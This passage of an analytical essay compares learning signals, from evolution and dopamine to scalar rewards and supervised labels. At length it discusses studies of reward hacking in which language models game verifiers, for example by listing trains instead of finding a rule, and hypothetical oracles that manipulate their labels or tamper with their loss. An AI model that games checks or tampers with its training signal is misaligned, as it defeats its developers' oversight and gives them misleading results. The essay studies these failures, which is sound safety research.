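Both a and b start at 0, so the loss is 1. The second term has zero slope where a and b are equal, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to a and b are both −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises both numbers to 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.81. A mutation that raises only a to 0.1 increases the loss to about 101, so selection rejects it.

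But the modules have no protection against very small mutations. Raising a alone by 0.00001 lowers the first term by 0.00001 and raises the second by only 0.000001, so selection would keep the change. Gradient descent works this smoothly only if the copies match exactly. If a were greater than b by just 0.001, the second term would add 20 to the derivative for a, and any learning rate above 0.00005 would push the copies further apart at each step.

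*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows that, in general, a genetic algorithm with small mutations moves down the gradient on average. The algorithm starts with a parent, which is a list of numbers. In each generation, it makes several offspring by adding random noise of size σ to every number, and the offspring with the lowest loss replaces the parent unless the parent's loss is lower. If σ is small, only the part of the noise that points up or down the slope affects the loss. Selection favours the downhill part, and the sideways part stays random, so it averages to zero. The average step therefore points exactly against the gradient. With one offspring per generation, its length is about 0.4σ.

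The algorithm needs only a ranking of the offspring, not the size of the differences between them. But extra offspring soon stop being worth evaluating. By Whitelam's formula, 1,000 offspring per generation give only about nine times as much progress as one.

In a test on a network with 241 parameters, the average loss over 480 runs closely followed that of gradient descent until the slope became small compared with the effect of the mutations.

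The sideways noise still slows learning, because it raises the loss wherever the loss curves upwards. Whitelam estimates that selection is slower than gradient descent by a factor of 2π times the effective rank, which Malladi and colleagues use in their analysis of MeZO to measure how many directions matter. If a billion directions all curved equally, selection would be about six billion times slower. In many neural networks, though, a few directions curve sharply and most are nearly flat. For such networks with a billion parameters, the formula gives a slowdown factor of between 25 and about 2,000 across the range of curvature patterns that Whitelam cites. The formula assumes that the loss never curves downwards, which is not always true of real networks, so Whitelam presents it as a rough scaling argument.

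Under the same formula, the difficulty in the two-module example depends on how many parameters each copy has. If each had a million, the copies could differ in a million directions that raise the objective equally, and selection would be about six million times slower than gradient descent. With one parameter per copy, the slowdown would be slight. The missing derivative therefore makes a large difference in some problems and a modest one in others, even though both methods minimise the same number.

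Following the gradient on average is also a limited kind of equivalence. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the slope can give the average step a direction, so many different methods would follow the gradient on average. Their random variation around that average can still differ. For example, if every training example changes two parameters by the same amount, gradient descent on randomly chosen examples always moves the two together, while mutations move them independently. Real evolution differs further from Whitelam's algorithm because it has discrete genes, sexual reproduction and an environment that changes as other species evolve.

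### Selecting genomes and training brains

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the comparison with evolution for a different reason. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point in AI development when a system's abilities suddenly start growing much faster. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew enormously in the last few thousand years, while human genes changed very little.

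Pope's explanation is that evolution selects genomes, and genomes do not store what an animal learns. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one individual makes about 1.2 billion updates before evolution makes one. Nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, but humans keep some of it through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes.

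AI developers instead put most of their computation into one large model and keep its weights, so Pope sees no comparable store of discarded learning that a model could suddenly start to use.

This argument holds with or without gradients. If evolution had received the exact derivative of fitness with respect to every gene, it would have improved genomes faster, but each animal's learning would still have been lost when the animal died. EGGROLL trains a network without a gradient, but it changes the network's own weights and keeps the result. Some methods that use gradients still resemble evolution in Pope's sense. For example, model-agnostic meta-learning uses them to find good starting weights, from which a network then learns each new task separately. In the version Pope discusses, this inner learning took 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer process, which is far below evolution's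 ratio.

A process that followed the gradient of fitness perfectly would still be adjusting genes, so Whitelam's result does not answer Pope's argument. Pope's argument also does not show that selection and gradient descent differ when both train the same weights. Someone who wants to apply a lesson from evolution to AI has to ask whether the lesson depends on what is adjusted or on how it is adjusted.

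Pope's conclusion, that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress, goes further than the explanation supports. If we know why abilities once grew suddenly, we can rule out another sudden rise from the same cause, but not one from a different cause. Pope accepts that AI systems could cause one by speeding up AI research or by collecting their own training data.

### One number for the whole brain

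Most of the brain's dopamine-releasing neurons are in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, and their fibres extend to many distant areas. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect rewards. Their activity resembled a reward prediction error. If juice worth 1 arrives unexpectedly, the error is 1. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the light raises the value from 0 to 1, so the error is 1 when the light appears and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1.

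A brain could improve a single quantity, such as the accuracy of a reach, while each neuron received its own teaching signal, so a scalar objective doesn't require scalar feedback. Some people argue that the brain must learn from scalar reinforcement because dopamine delivers the same number everywhere. This argument is only about feedback, and it holds only if every dopamine neuron sends the same signal and the brain has no other teaching signals.

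*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes a way to tell the two kinds of feedback apart. In a brain–machine interface, a computer records the activity of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and converts it into cursor movements. The experimenters choose the conversion, called the decoder, so they know how each neuron affects the cursor. They can also change the decoder and watch the monkey relearn the task.

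Portes and colleagues compare two learning rules that minimise the same number, the squared distance between the cursor and its target. Their supervised rule receives the error as a vector. To use it, the brain must estimate how each neuron affects the cursor, and the estimate is bound to be wrong after the experimenters change the decoder. Their reinforcement learning rule, a form of node perturbation, receives only the negative squared distance as its reward and needs no such estimate.

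Suppose two neurons drive a cursor that moves left and right. The new decoder gives the first neuron a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, while the brain's estimate of the weights is 0.8 and 0.6. If the cursor should move right, the best change is to raise the activity of the first neuron and leave the second alone. The supervised rule raises them in the proportions 0.8 and 0.6 every time. This still improves the cursor's position, but the rule is biased because it consistently changes a neuron that has no effect. The reinforcement learning rule is noisy and changes both neurons erratically, but over many trials the changes to the second cancel out.

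An experimenter could look for this bias without measuring any synapses. Portes and colleagues compare how neural activity develops from moment to moment early and late in learning, then check which rule better predicts the change. The test worked on simulated networks that had learned by one rule or the other, but this doesn't show which rule real monkeys use. The test also can't tell the rules apart if the brain's estimate of the decoder is nearly perfect, because both rules then predict the same average change. Correlated noise between neurons would also bias the reinforcement learning rule, so the experimenter has to account for it.

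Millidge, who has worked on brain-like substitutes for backpropagation, thinks that bias in the gradient becomes more harmful as networks grow. Most of these substitutes follow a slightly wrong gradient. They do well in small networks, where a roughly correct direction is good enough, but fail in large ones. Millidge suggests looking for an unbiased rule that a brain could implement, even if it is much noisier, and hoping that the brain is large enough to average out the noise. This could be demanding, since Werfel and colleagues found that the slowdown from node perturbation in their linear network grew with the number of outputs.

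Steven Byrnes argues that the brain uses both scalar feedback and corrections that specify the right response. Someone who has just been hit on the head should have flinched a second or two earlier, and someone who notices a salty taste should already have been salivating. Simple inborn circuits can identify the right response after the event and send it as a correction to the part of the brain that controls that response. Byrnes proposes that dopamine neurons deliver some of these corrections, in which case dopamine would not be a single broadcast signal.

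Byrnes expects the brain to learn what to think or plan from a single overall reward. A person may never have had exactly the same thought before, and there are far too many possible thoughts for each to have its own correction signal. An inborn circuit also could not supply the right answer to a mathematics problem. Byrnes has since withdrawn many of the anatomical details of this proposal, though he mostly stands by the reasons for having several teaching signals. The proposal also requires the developing brain to connect each correction signal to the right output, so that the signal for a missed flinch does not train salivation. Byrnes suspects that chemical cues guide this wiring.

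## Arguments about values and reward hacking

Some arguments about scalar signals concern what a trained system will do, whatever its learning speed. The same test applies to them.

### One number for many values

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discovered new opening sequences although nobody had made openings a goal. The paper adds that a single number can combine several objectives with different weights.

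In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that a scalar reward could produce some of these abilities, such as learning and imitation, but deny that it can deal adequately with conflicting objectives. The disagreement goes back to at least 2015, when Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to a blog version of their argument, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

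Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose a self-driving car has three ways of driving. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced option, which most passengers would prefer. A different formula can select it while still producing one number. For example, if the score is the lower of the two ratings, the three options score 0, 0 and 4.

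Reinforcement learning makes such a fix harder because it usually adds up the rewards from many steps. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the current step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that such a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking is based on a weighted sum of them.

Even a single goal can be impossible to express as a sum of rewards. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and its owner wants a light on in exactly one of them. Switching on the first light earns a, switching on the second earns b, and leaving a light off earns nothing. The owner prefers one light to none, so a and b must both be positive. But then two lights earn a + b, which is more than either earns alone. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an exclusive-or ordering like this one to show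 the limits of several ways of specifying objectives. It also cites a result by Miura that rewards with several dimensions can't express every task either.

These results don't refute Silver and colleagues, whose definition allows the reward to depend on the whole history. The owner could inspect both rooms at the end and give a reward of 1 if exactly one light was on. The reward would still be a single number, though the robot would wait longer for it.

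A single-number score cannot represent some preferences. Suppose a passenger won't accept any increase in the risk of a crash for a faster trip, and compares speeds only between equally safe trips. These preferences are *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A score that multiplies safety by a million before adding speed comes close, but it would still rank a faster trip higher if the increase in risk were small enough. Utility theory normally excludes such preferences by assuming *continuity*, which here means that the passenger would accept some tiny increase in the risk of a crash to arrive earlier. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops this assumption and identifies when a reward needs two dimensions.

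A lexicographic rule ranks every pair of trips, so in principle it could guide training without being expressed as a single number. But it is unclear whether anyone's values are lexicographic, since nearly everyone who drives accepts some extra risk to save time.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a fixed combination of objectives adapts badly. If fuel becomes much more expensive, a car that learned from a combined reward has to learn again with new weights. A car that learned from separate scores for time, comfort, safety and fuel could have prepared several driving styles in advance and could switch immediately. Suppose time and fuel have equal weights and a trip earns a total of 5. It might have scored 8 for time and 2 for fuel, or 5 for both. If the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, the first trip is worth 3.2 and the second is worth 5, but a learner that stored only the total can't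 tell which trip it was. This part of their argument is about feedback, because separate scores would solve the problem even if the learner always maximised a single weighted sum.

The objections to a scalar objective apply equally to a supervised loss. A loss for a medical test must weigh missed diseases against false alarms, and its derivative shows only how to improve the combination someone chose. A target can help indirectly, because a recording of a careful driver contains a trade-off that nobody had to write as a formula. But the driver still had to make that trade-off, and another driver might have made a different one. If 60% of the labels for a situation are "brake" and 40% are "swerve", minimising cross-entropy teaches a model to give those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which reflects how people disagree without showing who is right.

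Vamplew and colleagues' strongest argument is about safety, and it would hold even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent system takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. They would rather have people specify several objectives, choose among the trade-offs that the system offers, and review the results. For example, if a parrot got loose in an automated factory, such a system could detect that it had never balanced an animal's safety against production before, and refer the decision to a person.

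The best reply is that a system with several scores still has to choose one action, so some rule must combine them. Vamplew and colleagues include such a rule in their proposal. This makes the trade-off easier to see and change, but the trade-off may still be wrong. Each score can also be wrong. For example, a safety score based on reported accidents would improve if the system discouraged reporting. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

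The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, about the abilities that arise from maximising a reward, from the claim that rewards can represent all goals. A system might become very capable by maximising a reward that represents human values badly, which is what Vamplew and colleagues fear.

### Whether a label can be gamed

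If nobody can write a score that captures what people want, developers could instead train a system on examples of what people want. Wei Dai (2019) argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that training on examples is safer than reinforcement learning because it rules out *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers intended.

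Dai's proposal concerns an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to use the answer or train on it. If the draw selects training, nobody reads the answer. People or other systems produce a label independently, and a secure program measures the distance between the answer and the label. The oracle can't predict the draw, so it can't behave well only during training. Dai reasoned that the oracle would have nothing to manipulate, because the program only compares the answer with the label.

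The main protection against reward hacking is a fixed target, because when outputs are scored by their distance to it, none can score better than the target itself. By contrast, an evaluator who doesn't know Australia's capital might give "Canberra" 0.8 and a confident paragraph about Sydney 0.9. A learner that maximises this score will eventually choose Sydney, whether it samples answers or follows the derivative of a reward model, as the speech model that learned to add mouth clicks did.

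Reinforcement learning can have the same protection. If a program gives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other, REINFORCE may learn slowly, but only "Canberra" gets a reward. However, the target must cover everything that matters about the output.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a task where language models could pass the check without finding the rule they were asked for. They described some trains to the models and asked for a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checking program had the correct direction for every train, but it accepted any output that produced those directions, including a list of which trains went east. To detect such shortcuts, they renamed the trains and cars and checked the same output again, because a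 real rule still works after the change while a list of the old names fails.

GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Models without this kind of reinforcement learning, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took none, but they differ from GPT-5 mini in many other ways. In a more informative, controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two identical models with different checkers. With the original checker, a gap opened between the scores before and after renaming and kept growing. When the reward came from the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero. The better checker therefore prevented the gaming without any demonstrations of correct rules.

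*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measures gaming in the same model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO training on 320 sampled responses with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The table gives average results on test problems.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
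|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of those accepted | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs changed in the same direction. Starting from a different mixture of supervised examples gave a similar result, with correct answers falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. Reward training clearly increased the gaming, but the experiment does not directly compare the two methods, because GRPO started from the supervised model and no comparison model received more supervised training instead. The supervised model also had this problem, since about 39% of its answers were wrong but passed the checker.

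Developers may not notice such a decline if they watch only the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Training can still favour correct answers when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and a random 20% of wrong ones, and each accepted answer receives a reward of 1. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.9, and wrong ones 0.2. But if the checker accepts every wrong answer written in a certain style, those answers receive a reward of 1, more than the average for correct answers. The evidence in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) broadly fits this distinction between random and systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues found that errors in up to 20% of verdicts changed the final reward on validation problems by less than a point, while Egashira and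 colleagues found that systematic errors could delay training, stall it or make it collapse.

Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates reward hacking or whether the model was already capable of it. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, Zhang's comparison suggests that a trained model's wrong programs were already among those the original model wrote. Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking that starts with a very small amount of contaminated data. Both findings could be right, because a policy gradient can reward a trick only after the model has tried it, and a rare trick can then become common.

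Making the learner larger does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge whose verdicts matched those of a stronger panel 76% to 82% of the time. On medical questions, the rate at which the judge gave undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, with learners of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

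Such results encourage proposals to rely more on imitation. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* favours developing capabilities through pure language modelling, and accepts reinforcement learning from human feedback as long as it doesn't greatly increase capabilities. A common compromise is to train on rewards but penalise the model for moving away from a purely predictive version of itself. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour.

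### When the label is the problem

Even when the comparison between a model's answer and the label is secure, the label can be wrong. If the labels name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss is lowest when the model answers "Sydney". Supervised training also teaches the model any tricks in its examples, although it doesn't search for new ones as reward training does.

An answer may also influence its own label. If everyone trusts an oracle that forecasts a fall in a company's share price, they may sell their shares and cause the fall. Suppose investors overreact, so that a forecast of y leads to an actual price of d = 2y − 90. A forecast of 90 comes true, but a forecast of 100 leads to a price of 110. If the loss is ½(y − d)², the first forecast has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 50. A learner that tried different forecasts and received only the loss would therefore move from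 100 towards 90, the self-fulfilling forecast.

The usual supervised derivative, y − d, treats the label as fixed. At a forecast of 100 it is −10, so the learner raises the forecast. But raising it to 101 moves the price to 112 and increases the loss to 60.5. The supervised update leaves out the forecast's effect on the price, so it doesn't search for forecasts that come true by influencing people. It can still arrive at one by accident. For example, if investors reacted less strongly, with d = 0.5y + 45, the same update would lead to a forecast of 90.

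Dai's proposal avoids this by hiding the answer until the label exists. A commenter pointed out that the proposal may fail when several groups run their own oracles. Each group hides its own forecast during training, but the other groups' forecasts may still influence the price, so the oracles could learn manipulative predictions from one another.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised the more basic objection that a capable oracle might interfere with the physical computer that calculates the loss. Dai thought this much less likely with a simple comparison than with a reward, and another commenter replied that gradient descent would not train the oracle to interfere. But Dai then recognised that two oracles could behave identically throughout training even if one tries to give answers close to the label and the other tries to lower the number the computer outputs. They would behave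 differently only if they had a chance to tamper with the computer. Even an oracle that tried to reduce the true distance between its answer and the label might do so by changing the label.

Dai later narrowed the original claim. A supervised loss is usually simpler to calculate than a reward, which makes it harder to hack. A supervised learner also doesn't explore, so it can't discover a hack by accident and have training reinforce it. But if training produced a model with its own goal of achieving a low loss, that model could still plan to tamper with the loss or the label.

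The learning rule may also affect the risk. A commenter, Ofer, imagined a rule that leaves a model unchanged after a success and replaces all its parameters with random ones after a failure. Over time, the surviving models would be those whose actions also helped them succeed at later tasks, even though each score covered only one task. Ofer later withdrew this argument for gradient descent, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

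### What a trained model aims at

Two oracles could have identical training records, which raises the question of what goals a model learns from a score. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reinforcement learner will not necessarily seek reward. The main claim covers policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, in which the reward scales the updates but the model need not receive it as an input or represent it.

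In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. During training, the robot's decisions depend on recognising rubbish and picking it up, so the updates strengthen those computations. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. Turner expects a robot that already cares about tidying not to press it, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and make the robot care less about tidying.

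A common response is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce models that want it. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that accompanies the reward. If a robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours robots that seek reward, the goal or red objects. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly want other things.

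Turner extends this argument to supervised losses, which also change a model without necessarily becoming its goal. Turner notes that people use "loss" to mean the calculation a computer performs, the mathematical function, a supposed representation of the developer's goal, or something that a model might care about. The last meaning is itself ambiguous, because a model that "wants a low loss" might want to make accurate predictions or want a particular location in computer memory to contain a small number.

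A richer target doesn't settle which internal rule or aim a model learns, because several may produce the outputs that the labels specify in training. Suppose a model learns to recognise the 95 keyboard characters from images in which every "g" is blue and nothing else is. Each label gives the model a correction for all 95 outputs. But a rule based on the shape of the "g" and a rule based on its colour produce the same outputs on every training image, so they have the same loss. They would produce different outputs for a black "g", which the training images don't include.

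The main objection, from Paul Christiano, is that rewards are rarely perfect, so a model that understands its situation and chooses whatever will earn the most reward should do better than one that simply tries to complete the task. Suppose a cleaning robot that tidies properly gets an average rating of 0.90, while one that works out what the rater will notice gets 0.93. Over a long training run, that difference would favour the second robot. Lukas Finnveden adds that human feedback may almost always give reward-seeking models a small advantage.

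Steven Byrnes replies that a robot might come to care about tidying before it discovers the advantage, and then avoid the experiences that would change its values. Training also favours some solutions for reasons other than reward. But Byrnes would weaken the claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". Christiano also considers humans weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns rewards.

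Other critics question how new or widely applicable the argument is. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on models that acquire their own objectives, already contained the central point, according to one of its co-authors. Richard Ngo considers Turner's version too strong and suspects that fewer researchers had made the mistake than Turner believed. Turner accepts that some algorithms maximise reward explicitly, that the choice of algorithm may matter, and that people often care about pleasure to some extent. The argument applies less well to an agent that predicts future rewards and plans to obtain them than to a model trained with REINFORCE.

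The experiments on gaming don't settle the dispute. A model that lists trains instead of finding a rule may be aiming for a high score, or it may have learned a habit of listing things. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a new checker rejects lists but accepts some other shortcut. A model aiming for the score should switch to the new shortcut, while one with the habit would keep producing lists. Either result would be a failure of training for the developer, so a badly designed reward is a problem even if Turner's argument is correct.

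The safety arguments depend on the following properties:

| Argument | What it depends on | What could change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One score cannot represent conflicting values (Vamplew and colleagues) | How the objective ranks outcomes | A better scoring rule or, for lexicographic preferences, more than one number |
| A single score makes it hard to adapt to new priorities (Vamplew and colleagues) | Whether the feedback includes a separate score for each objective | Recording the separate scores |
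| Supervised training cannot be gamed (Dai) | A correct target for the whole output, which the model cannot influence | A wrong label, a label the model can influence, or a check that covers only part of the output |
| A trained model need not seek reward or low loss (Turner) | Which of several aims consistent with training the model acquires | Evidence that training favours models that aim at the score itself |
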